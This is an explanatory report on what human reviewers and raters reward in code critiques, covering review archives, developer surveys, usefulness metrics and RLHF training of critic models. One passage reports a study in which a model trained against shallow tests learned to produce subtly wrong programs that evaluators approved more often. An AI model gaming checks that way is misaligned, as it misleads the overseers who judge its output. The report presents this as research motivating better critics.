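# What Human Reviewers Reward When They Judge Critiques of Code

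## Code critiques and the ways people judge them

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it joins the project's shared code. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks questions and suggests improvements. The resulting critique consists of one or more comments listing claimed problems. People used to write nearly all critiques, but language models now write many of them, and some work as reviewers on live projects. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a set of agents that review code on the hosting site GitHub (Smith, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, 2026).

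A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to write critiques. Some critic models learn from human judgments about which critique is better, so it matters what reviewers reward. A reviewer may like a critique because it identifies a real bug, but also because it is short, includes a fix, agrees with what the author meant to do, or sounds confident.

### From a proposed change to a merge

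Most teams review code through pull requests. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The code's author edits a separate copy of the code and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the main copy. Reviewers, who may be people or AI systems, read the changed lines and comment on particular ones. They can approve the change, reject it or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the author edits the code and they review it again. According to GitHub's *Giving reviews*, a reviewer can also supply replacement text that the author can apply with one click. At Google, the author may merge only after resolving every comment and getting another engineer's approval.

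Suppose a web shop's programmer proposes this invented function:

```python
def shipping_fee(prices):
    """Orders of 50 euros or more ship free. Other orders pay 5 euros."""
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function has one bug. Shipping should be free for an order of exactly 50 euros, but `total > 50` is false for that order, so the function charges 5 euros. A reviewer sends back four comments.

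| Line | Comment | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| `if total > 50:` | An order of exactly 50 euros pays the fee, against the description. Use `>=`. | Correct bug report |
| `for p in prices:` | `price` would be a clearer name than `p`. | Nitpick |
| `total += p` | This crashes on an empty order, because `total` has no value yet. | Hallucinated bug |
| `return 5` | Put 50 and 5 in named constants, so that later price changes are easier to make. | Maintainability suggestion |

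The comment about the crash is wrong. The function sets `total` to 0 before the loop, so an empty list produces a fee of 5 euros.

The author changes `>` to `>=`, renames `p`, replies that the empty order works, and leaves the constants for later. The reviewer approves and the author merges. Two of the four comments led to an edit. Anyone who later counts edits will weight the bug fix and the new variable name equally.

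### Kinds of comment, and two measures of a critique

The usual way to sort such comments, by whether they concern functional or evolvability defects, goes back to *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009). A functional defect, such as a logic error or missing validation, may make the system fail when it runs. An evolvability defect leaves the code working but makes it harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. Researchers now often write "maintainability" for "evolvability". *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used this scheme to sort the findings of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models.

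Separating functional defects from evolvability defects requires a rule, because untidy code leads to bugs. If someone later raises the free-shipping limit in one place and forgets another, the bare number 50 will have helped cause a failure. Mäntylä and Lassenius saw that nearly every evolvability defect makes code more error-prone in this way, so they did not count error-proneness as a functional defect. Otherwise, the evolvability class would have been nearly empty.

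A nitpick is a true but trivial complaint. Most nitpicks, like the one about `p`, are about maintainability. Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests marking them "Nit" so that the author knows which comments can wait. A hallucinated bug is a claimed problem that does not exist in the code. People make such claims too, and Mäntylä and Lassenius classed them separately as false positives.

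Precision is the share of claimed problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the critique identifies. The four comments on `shipping_fee` include two bug claims, the boundary error and the crash. Only the boundary error is real, so precision for bugs is 50%. It is the function's only bug, so recall is 100%. If every kind of complaint counts, three of the four claims are true and precision rises to 75%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether nitpicks count as real problems.

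Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. Researchers instead use reference bugs, which someone planted or caught earlier, and check whether a critique includes them. This doesn't show whether the critique missed other bugs.

A second critique of `shipping_fee` might contain only two comments, the one about `p` and the one about constants. Both are true, but the critique misses the bug. Choosing the better critique overall is called a preference judgment. Someone choosing between this critique and the one with the bug report and the false alarm must weigh the missed bug against the false claim, and we can't tell from the choice alone how they weighed them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT, posed almost the same choice.

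### How preference judgments train a critic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference judgments to train models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI used the method on InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and Lambert (2025) explains the general method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a critic model, the method works as follows.

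1. The critic model, which can already write passable critiques, produces several critiques of the same piece of code.
2. A rater compares them and picks the better one. Raters are people whom a company pays to score or compare critiques of code that is not their own project.
3. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a critique and gives out a single number. The number should be higher for critiques that raters would prefer.
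4. The critic model writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring critiques become more likely.

The link between scores and choices usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives critique A the score $r_A$ and critique B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

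$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Let A be the tidy critique of `shipping_fee`, with its two true but minor comments, and let B be the critique with the bug report and the false alarm. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. This is about 0.37 if the rater picked A and about 1.17 if the rater picked B. Training lowers the total penalty by raising the scores of chosen critiques and lowering the scores of rejected ones.

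The formula has no term for whether the code contains a bug, so bugs affect the scores only through the raters' choices. By the fourth step the raters are no longer involved, and the critic model is learning from a prediction of their preferences. If raters often picked the tidy critique, the training would favour tidy critiques of code that no rater ever saw. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can optimise it too far. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and here the false comment about the crash is as confident as the true one about the boundary.

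### Why researchers proposed critic models

The idea of a critic model came from a weakness in using this kind of training for models that write code. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that it is hard to spot every bug in a codebase, and that a model trained on human evaluations may come to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss. The problem gets worse as models improve, because their mistakes become subtler, a point OpenAI made again in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

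An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later supported this worry. The researchers trained a small model to write programs for algorithmic puzzles. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each puzzle, because a pilot study had found that their evaluators mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after the model's training than of those written before it, though the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the trained model's programs were partly wrong but still passed every test the students wrote.

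That model wrote programs, not critiques, and its reward imitated a quick human check instead of coming from preference judgments, so the result does not measure how training affects a critic. It does show that training against a shallow check can raise approval without changing correctness, even when the judges can program and are trying to be right.

OpenAI addressed this problem with critic models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) started from the idea that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. In `shipping_fee`, for example, a tired reader may overlook the `>` sign, but can verify the bug in a few seconds once a comment mentions an order of exactly 50 euros.

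Researchers tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They trained this early critic to imitate critiques written by people, not on preference judgments. Then they asked people to list the flaws in summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit them. Those with help found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

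A longer list of critiques is weak evidence by itself, because people who see many critiques may accept false ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and record it. This flaw served the same purpose as a reference bug in code. Readers with help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. The writers also judged whether each criticism of their summaries was valid. They judged 71% valid when readers had help and 73% when readers did not. Recall of the planted flaws therefore rose with help, while precision stayed roughly level.

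Summaries are an easy case because people understand them well, and OpenAI estimated that evaluating one takes about ten minutes. Checking a claim about a large program can take much longer, which weakens the argument that verifying is easy. There is also a problem of regress, because the later CriticGPT learned from preference judgments, so the people it was supposed to help were also deciding what counted as a good critique.

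### Three judges

Much of the evidence on "what people value in code review" comes from three different people making different choices.

Reviewers choose what to comment on. Old pull requests contain many of these comments, and a critic model can learn to imitate them. But some problems are much easier to see than others. Kamalı and colleagues note that a comment on naming or documentation often needs only the changed lines, while finding a functional bug requires understanding the whole change and how the code behaves. In `shipping_fee`, the rule about 50 euros is right above the bug. In a real shop's code, the rule might be in another file, while the short name `p` would still be easy to see. Reviewers also look for more than bugs. Google considers it more important that other engineers can understand a change than that the change is correct, so a reviewer there who comments on clarity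 is doing what the company wants.

The code author chooses what to act on, and knows things that nobody else does. If the shop does charge for orders of exactly 50 euros and the description is out of date, the author is right to reject the comment about the boundary, however good it looks from outside. An author with a deadline may also ignore a real bug, or apply a needless one-click fix because that is quicker than arguing. Studies of AI reviewers often count these reactions as a resolution rate, the share of comments that someone marked resolved or that a code change followed. According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, the person who opened the pull request and anyone with permission to edit the code can mark a conversation resolved. They may do so after a fix or after a reply explaining why there will be none, so a comment marked resolved did not necessarily lead to a code change.

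Paid raters choose between whole critiques. They did not write the code, will not have to maintain it, and usually cannot ask about the organization's policies. Their advantage over the code's author is that they see several critiques of the same code side by side, sometimes with a description of a reference bug to check them against. Without that description, they have to find the bug themselves or trust the critique.

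Each of the three can approve of a comment for reasons unrelated to bugs, and each can overlook a real bug. The question is how often this happens, and whether approval from any of them rises with the number of real bugs found. If it does, a critic model trained to win approval will also learn to catch errors like the one in `shipping_fee`. If not, the model may win just as much approval by suggesting a better name for `p`.

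## What human reviewers comment on: counts from review archives

Researchers have sorted thousands of archived code review comments by type. In most of their counts, complaints about maintainability outnumber complaints about bugs by roughly three to one.

### Where the 75:25 ratio comes from

Mäntylä and Lassenius found the ratio in two different settings. At a company that makes engineering-design software, Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings, recorded them and listed 388 defects. Students on a software-quality course held another 23 reviews and logged 371. Maintainability problems made up over 70% of the findings in both settings. Functional defects made up about 20% at the company and 13% among the students, and the rest were false alarms. Without the false alarms, the maintainability share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. When the researchers could not tell whether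 a finding was a maintainability problem or a functional defect, they counted it as functional, so the count is more likely to overstate functional defects than to understate them.

Most maintainability comments are more than nitpicks. Only about 10% of these findings concerned layout, such as indentation and blank lines. At the company, 55% concerned the structure of the code, such as functionality that belonged in another module.

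A list of complaints doesn't show which ones the code author acted on. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied what changed between the code an author submitted and the code the project accepted. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation program written mostly in C. They classified more than 1,400 changes by hand. Maintainability changes made up 81% of a random sample from ConQAT, 75% of a sample of its most recent tasks, and 69% of the GROMACS sample. Edits to explanatory comments in the code were the most common type, at about 20%.

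Reviewers' comments prompted 78–90% of these changes, and code authors made nearly all the others without being asked. In the two ConQAT samples, 7% and 9% of comments led to no change, as did 35% in GROMACS, where author and reviewer agreed to drop them. This study's ratio therefore describes the problems that somebody fixed, not all those raised, as the 2009 ratio does.

A few large tasks account for much of the samples. One task supplied 93 of the 216 changes from GROMACS, and another supplied 208 of the 892 in the random ConQAT sample. The 69% figure for GROMACS could easily have been different if its large task had been another kind of work. The agreement between the two studies is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

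In a later count, the share of functional comments depends on which comments are included. Turzo and Bosu labelled 1,828 review comments, and *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints their totals. The seven functional types add up to 240 comments, or 13% of the total. The total also includes 445 questions, design discussions and compliments, and 158 false alarms. Excluding those leaves only valid complaints, of which 20% are functional.

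### The expectation gap at Microsoft

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 Microsoft programmers to rank their reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects came first for 44%, and improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness came first for 39%. They also sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads and found that only 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) were about code improvements. Most of the defect comments pointed to small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, though managers and programmers had hoped for deeper remarks about design.

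The gap is real, but the 44% and 14% figures exaggerate it. The first is a share of people and the second is a share of comments, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The 570 comments also include code authors' replies and reviewers' questions about what a change was for. Among comments about either defects or code improvements, 32% are about defects, a larger share than in the studies of ConQAT and GROMACS.

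Another Microsoft figure is often cited for this result. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) wrote in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, and that at least 50% concern maintainability. Their paper, a two-page summary of a talk, gives no sample, method or citation for the 15%. It cites Bacchelli and Bird on the purposes of review but doesn't connect the 15% to their similar figure of 14%. The 15% may come from Microsoft's internal data or from the earlier study, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

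The paper's title is also stronger than its number supports, because a low share of comments about bugs is compatible with a useful rate of finding them. If a review contains 20 comments and three of them report real bugs, the share is 15%, but the review has still caught three bugs. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites an estimate that a reviewer who reads slowly enough finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing.

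### Comments about understandability

Much of the maintainability group consists of requests to make code easier to read. Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, read 2,401 comments on particular lines of code in open-source Java projects. Of these, 1,012 (42%) were requests for more understandable code. The researchers examined 385 of the requests more closely. Code authors had accepted 323 (83.9%), and projects later reversed only two of the accepted changes.

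Code authors accept most comments of all kinds. The overall rate was 65% in GROMACS and above 90% in ConQAT, so 83.9% is unremarkable and needn't indicate strong approval. Many of the requests also took little effort, such as deleting an unused constant.

The understandability category depends partly on the researchers' interpretation, because reviewers gave understandability as their reason in only 50 of the 385 comments and the researchers inferred it for the other 335. Reviewers also disagree about what is readable. In one project a reviewer asked the author to replace an `if` statement with a one-line conditional expression, and in another a reviewer asked for the reverse. A critic model can learn each project's habits from such comments, but those habits may not follow a general rule.

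### ChatGPT and human reviewers on the same changes

Archives contain only what human reviewers noticed and chose to write. Giving the same code to a reviewer with different habits can show what they left out. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) did this in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They collected 447 human comments that recommended an improvement, all from merged pull requests in Java and Python projects. Of these, 266 (60%) asked for refactoring, which means improving code without changing its behaviour. They then gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, each file that a human had commented on, with its changes, and asked for a list of issues. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations behind the models of late 2026.

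ChatGPT wrote 1,290 comments, and 1,189 of them matched no human comment. It made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 of the 447 cases (10%), or in 103 cases (23%) if vaguer comments and different solutions count. When it was given more of the surrounding code, exact matches fell to 4%, and it found nothing wrong with 56% of the pull requests.

An unmatched comment can still be useful. The researchers sampled 292 of the unmatched comments and felt able to judge 269. They considered 43% meaningful, 25% wrong or irrelevant, and 32% generic, such as requests to double-check a change. If 43% holds for all 1,189 unmatched comments, ChatGPT raised about 500 worthwhile points that no human had raised, more than the 447 in the whole human list. But the researchers did not work on these projects, and the projects' own developers might have found fewer of the points worth their time.

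ChatGPT and the human reviewers tended to catch different bugs. A change to Certbot, a tool that manages security certificates for websites, was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names if they grew too long, but the code stored the shortened second list in the first list's variable. ChatGPT reported this mistake, which the human review had missed. But ChatGPT missed every faulty `if` condition that human reviewers had caught, the same kind of error as the `>` in `shipping_fee`.

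Newer models also reproduce few human comments, at least on one unusual kind of file. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied instruction files, which use ordinary prose to tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. They gave three review agents, using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, access to the whole project. The agents recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns in the researchers' benchmark.

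In the original reviews of these files, human reviewers focused more on substance than AI reviewers did. Completeness and factual correctness accounted for 24.6% of human concerns and 5.4% of AI concerns, while surface structure accounted for 2.8% and 19.0%, respectively. No compiler or test suite can check prose instructions before a person reads them. That may be why human reviewers found so many factual errors there, and it suggests that reviewers' comments depend heavily on what earlier checks have not caught.

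### Reviews of AI-written code

AI agents now open pull requests, and they may make different mistakes than people do. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on such pull requests into 12 themes. Functional correctness, logic and feature development formed the largest theme, with 38.5% of comments, followed by refactoring (14%), documentation (11.4%) and style (10.3%).

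The 38.5% for the leading theme in reviews of AI-written code can't be compared with the older 25% for functional comments, because the theme is much wider. Its keywords include "approach", "pattern" and "helper", and Mäntylä and Lassenius would have classed a suggestion to try another approach as maintainability. The scheme has no separate class for bug fixes, so the higher figure doesn't show that reviewers of AI-written code complain about bugs more often than the 75:25 ratio would predict.

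Some of the comments probably came from software, too, since Haider and Zimmermann describe no step for removing bots, and a count that mixes bots with people can't show what people comment on. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports earlier research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing of AI-written pull requests. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), bots and people left similar numbers of comments on the pull requests of GitHub's Copilot agent. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 5.5% of bots' comments concerned refactoring and 14.0% concerned bug fixes, while over half fell into a residual class, mainly remarks on configuration.

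Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* They removed bot comments and hand-labelled 340 comments on merged AI-written pull requests, using a scheme close to the older ones. Among core developers, the most active fifth of the sample, 24.9% of comments were functional and 52.8% were about maintainability. Among the less active "peripheral" developers, the figures were 18.3% and 59.3%. Most of the other comments were questions and design discussions. The table omits these, along with false alarms, to make the studies easier to compare.

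| Study and sample | Who wrote the code | Maintainability : functional |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | People | 77:23 |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | People | 85:15 |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, random | People | 81:19 |
| Beller and colleagues, ConQAT, recent | People | 75:25 |
| Beller and colleagues, GROMACS | People | 69:31 |
| Bacchelli and Bird, Microsoft | People | 68:32 |
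| Turzo and Bosu, from Nguyen and colleagues | People | 80:20 |
| Cynthia and colleagues, core developers | AI agents | 68:32 |
| Cynthia and colleagues, peripheral developers | AI agents | 76:24 |

Both results for AI-written code fall within the range for human-written code, so the ratio roughly holds. But the evidence is thin. The AI-written pull requests date from before August 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. The sample also includes only merged pull requests, so it omits any that reviewers rejected for a serious bug. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 merged pull requests drew any comments.

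### From what reviewers write to what they value

It is tempting to conclude that reviewers care three times as much about maintainability as about bugs. To see why this doesn't follow, suppose that a change contains $n$ problems of some kind, that the reviewer notices a share $d$ of them, and that the reviewer bothers to write up a share $w$ of those. The expected number of comments is $n \times d \times w$. With F for functional and M for maintainability, the functional share of the comments is about

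$$\frac{n_F d_F w_F}{n_F d_F w_F + n_M d_M w_M}.$$

What reviewers value shows up mainly in $w$, but the archives record only the final comments. Three invented teams show how reviewers who value different things can produce the same archive.

| Team | Bugs: present, noticed, written up | Maintainability problems: present, noticed, written up | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its code well and puts bugs first | 2, 50%, 100% | 12, 50%, 50% | 1 functional, 3 maintainability |
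| Has trouble seeing bugs | 4, 25%, 100% | 3, 100%, 100% | 1 functional, 3 maintainability |
| Cares less about bugs | 2, 100%, 50% | 3, 100%, 100% | 1 functional, 3 maintainability |

All three teams produce a ratio of exactly 75:25, and only the third cares less about bugs than about maintainability.

Some evidence suggests that testing code before review leaves fewer bugs for reviewers to find. In both of Mäntylä and Lassenius's settings, programmers had tested their code before review. The researchers compared their results with an older experiment in which the code had passed only minimal tests. A larger share of the defects found in that experiment were functional, probably because of the lighter testing, according to Mäntylä and Lassenius.

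There is stronger evidence that bugs are hard to see. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other goal of review, and far more than improving the code. Of the respondents, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it.

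Reviewers sometimes write comments they don't think much of. One of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees called it embarrassing to find only formatting mistakes when the code contained real ones. In Turzo and Bosu's survey, practitioners rated reports of missing or wrongly built functionality as the most useful type of comment, though these made up under 1% of the archive. How often a type of comment appears also doesn't show how much it affects the decision to merge. Haider and Zimmermann found that documentation and style comments were more common on accepted pull requests than on rejected ones, while security was more often the main theme of rejected ones.

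Reviewers may have good reason to comment on maintainability. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to a poorly structured system, and 36% longer to fix errors in it, than they did with a better structured system that did the same job. A reviewer who asks for better structure may therefore be saving the team more time than one who reports a minor bug. The archives show that reviewers think such comments are worth writing, but not that a reviewer who had to choose would prefer one to a bug report.

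### What a model learns from human comments

Training a model to imitate reviewers removes the distinction between what they write and what they value. In the usual method, which Crupi and colleagues describe, the model receives the code an author submitted and learns to produce the comment a human reviewer wrote. The standard penalty has the same form as for a reward model, with the reviewer's comment in place of the rater's choice. Every comment counts in training, whether the reviewer thought it vital or wrote it just to have something to say.

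Consider a simplified model that must choose between a maintainability comment and a functional one, for code in which it can't tell whether there is a bug. Human reviewers of similar code wrote a maintainability comment 75% of the time. If the model gives that type the probability $q$, its average penalty is

$$L(q) = -0.75 \log q - 0.25 \log (1 - q).$$

The penalty is lowest where $0.75/q = 0.25/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.75$. Training therefore pushes the model towards the same mix as the archive. If engineers set the model to always produce its most likely comment, it will comment on maintainability in all such cases, and the output will be more lopsided than the training data.

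A model that can recognise a particular bug will do better than this, because it can raise the probability of a functional comment when the bug is present. But it also learns to repeat reviewers' oversights. Suppose the archive contains many functions with the boundary error from `shipping_fee`, and reviewers reported it in half of them. The model with the lowest penalty would report the error about half the time, even if it could recognise it every time. In the Certbot case, the human comments would have taught a model not to report a bug that ChatGPT caught.

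Filtering the archive for successful comments doesn't remove the problem. Oliveira and colleagues recommend accepted understandability changes as training data because projects rarely reverse them. Those changes suit a tool that makes code more readable, but they wouldn't train a critic to find bugs. Scoring can reinforce the same bias. Yang and colleagues note that evaluations of AI reviewers have moved towards measuring recall against human comments. By this measure, a model earns credit for repeating a reviewer's request to rename a variable but none for finding a bug that the reviewer overlooked.

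Engineers could give functional comments more weight in training. If 25% of an archive's comments are functional, counting each of them three times would balance them with the rest. But weighting would not add new examples of rare kinds of bug, or any examples of bugs that reviewers never wrote down. Of Turzo and Bosu's 1,828 comments, only 12 are about missing or wrongly built functionality, and only four are about timing errors between parts of a program that run at the same time.

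## What developers say they value: interviews and surveys

Review archives record only what reviewers wrote, so researchers had to ask developers what they value. Developers usually rank bug reports first. They also call many trivial comments useful, and some care a lot about wording.

### Useful and useless comments at Microsoft

Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), interviewed seven developers from four Microsoft projects. Each developer rated randomly chosen review comments on their own recent code as useful, somewhat useful or not useful. They rated 145 comments and called about 69% useful or somewhat useful.

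The developers considered most reports of functional defects useful. They especially valued comments about unusual cases in which the code might fail, such as an order of exactly 50 euros in `shipping_fee`. Over 60% of the "somewhat useful" comments concerned documentation, layout, code organization or the choice of solution. Some developers rated nitpicks useful, while others rated them only somewhat useful because they considered small corrections helpful for long-term upkeep but not essential.

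Most of the "not useful" comments were false alarms or asked for no change to the code. They included praise, questions reviewers asked for their own understanding, and remarks about work for a later release. A question may teach the reviewer something, but these developers considered it useful only if it improved their code.

The sample was small, at seven people, but they were rating comments on their own code, so they knew what each comment had done for them. Most later studies lack that information.

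### How a nearby edit came to mean "useful"

Bosu and colleagues wanted to study more comments than developers could rate, so they needed signs of usefulness that software could detect. They had noticed in the interviews that authors often responded to a useful comment by editing nearby code. They labelled another 844 comments themselves, merging "somewhat useful" with "useful", which put nitpicks in the useful class. Then they tested distance limits for the edit, from the same line to ten lines away, and found that one line worked best. Of the comments with an edit that close, 88% were useful, and these made up 78% of all useful comments.

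Researchers built a classifier to sort code review comments into useful and not useful. It first checks whether the code was edited within one line of the comment, then looks at the comment's status, such as "Resolved" or "Won't Fix". They ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, and it classed 34.5% as not useful.

Later papers often cite that figure as the share of useless comments at Microsoft, but it is a classifier's estimate. The researchers checked the classifier against five developers' ratings of 125 comments. It labeled as useful half of the 28 comments that the developers considered not useful, but mislabeled only six of the 97 that they found useful.

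Bosu and colleagues defined a useful comment as one that the code's author judged useful, and treated a nearby edit as evidence of that judgment. Other researchers have defined usefulness by such evidence alone. In *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, Rahman, Roy and Kula (2017) counted a comment as useful if it triggered an edit within ten lines. By this rule, 44.5% of 1,116 comments from four commercial projects were not useful. According to *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023), a dataset from Google's Chromium browser project instead identifies useful comments by authors' clicks on a "Done" button.

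Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, used a broader rule for OpenDev, a large open-source community formerly called OpenStack. They counted a comment as useful if the code's author said they accepted the point, made the suggested change or promised to deal with it later.

Applied mechanically, these rules give conflicting results even for the four comments on `shipping_fee`. In that example, the author changed `>` to `>=` and renamed `p`, which also changed the line `total += p`.

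| Comment | Edit within one line | Edit within ten lines | Author's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of exactly 50 euros pays the fee | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Rename `p` | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Crashes on an empty order (false) | Useful | Useful | Not useful |
| Put 50 and 5 in constants | Not useful | Useful | Useful, if the author promises to do it later |

The false comment about a crash passes both tests based on distance, because the author edited that line for another reason.

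Ahmed and Eisty (2026), in *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software*, collected 164,708 comments from ten projects and labelled them with a prediction model from their earlier work. The model classed 21% as not useful, ranging from 6% to 33% across projects. No developer on those projects rated the comments, so these labels are further removed from developers' own judgments. Some also look wrong, such as the "useful" label the model gave to a comment that reads, in full, "acknowledged."

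The same study found little or no correlation between thumbs-up reactions and the labels for predicted usefulness. The correlation was 0.02 overall and at most 0.10 in any project, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Either the reactions have little to do with usefulness, or the labels are too noisy to reveal a link. The study gives engineers no reason to treat a thumbs-up as a sign of a useful comment.

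| Comments | Who or what decided | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 145 | The code's authors | About 31% |
| Microsoft, 1.5 million | A classifier | 34.5% |
| Four commercial projects, 1,116 | Researchers, from edits within ten lines | 44.5% |
| OpenDev, 2,500 | Researchers, from the author's response | About 23% |
| Ten scientific projects, 164,708 | A prediction model | 21% |

Only the first row reports what code authors said. The differences between the rows may come from the rules as much as from the projects.

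### The OpenDev ranking

Turzo and Bosu also emailed a survey to 4,188 OpenDev developers, of whom 3,178 received it and 160 gave usable responses. An open question asked what makes a code review useful. The most common answer was finding defects, given by 44.4% of respondents, just ahead of improving code quality at 42.5%. The exact lead is uncertain because the table with these percentages also lists 126 respondents under finding defects, which would be 79%.

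Respondents then rated each type of comment out of five stars after reading a short definition. They also scored 32 real comments out of ten, two of each type, from screenshots that didn't name the type. The researchers halved the scores out of ten and averaged them with the star ratings. The table shows nine of the 15 types they ranked.

| Type of comment | By definition | By example | Average | Share of comments |
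|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrongly built functionality | 4.50 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 0.5% |
| Validation (handling of invalid values) | 3.81 | 4.50 | 4.16 | 3.7% |
| Logic | 4.51 | 3.71 | 4.11 | 2.3% |
| Interface (use of other parts of the system) | 4.19 | 4.00 | 4.10 | 1.6% |
| Solution approach | 4.12 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 8.5% |
| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 3.73 | 33.3% |
| Naming | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 3.5% |
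| Praise | 2.99 | 3.07 | 3.03 | 4.2% |
| Layout | 3.12 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 3.9% |

The top four types were all functional. Documentation came ninth and layout last. Still, 3.73 stars is a respectable score, and documentation trailed logic by less than half a star.

Respondents rated logic errors highest of any type when they read the definition, but slightly below naming when they saw two actual comments of each type. Turzo and Bosu suggest that some respondents found those particular errors less severe. With so few examples, one minor bug can lower the whole category's rating, so the reversal is weak evidence about logic errors in general. It does show that judging whether a comment reports a logic error is separate from judging whether it is useful.

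Questions ranked sixth, above documentation, although the Microsoft developers had called them not useful. Open-source contributors may be more willing to discuss a change. Another possible reason is that the OpenDev respondents were only imagining themselves as the author, and it is easier to appreciate a stranger's question without having to answer it.

### Wording and courtesy

About 28% of the OpenDev respondents mentioned appropriate language when they explained what makes a review useful. One wrote that "it's not only about what was written but also how it was written". Some of these answers were about clarity, including concrete examples, which can help an author check whether a bug is real. More were about constructive criticism and respect, which can make a claim easier to accept even when it is false.

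The survey didn't test whether courtesy changes the rating of the same bug report, and archives provide only indirect evidence. In the Microsoft data, 57% of comments with an "extremely negative" tone were useful, compared with about 79% of neutral or somewhat negative ones. But the tone-scoring software labeled 51% of all comments extremely negative, so it probably misclassified ordinary fault-finding as hostility.

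Ahmed and Eisty's 2026 study found correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 when it compared a politeness score with usefulness labels in four datasets. Most of those labels depend on whether the author acted on the review, so politeness may affect how authors feel about a review without much affecting what they edit.

### Thoroughness at Mozilla

A rating of one comment can't reflect what the rest of the review missed. *Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey, 2016) surveyed 88 core developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, about whole reviews. According to Rahman and colleagues, the developers associated quality mainly with thoroughness, and 38% named clear and thorough feedback as the key attribute of a good review. The survey also suggested that reviewers need to know the subject to review well.

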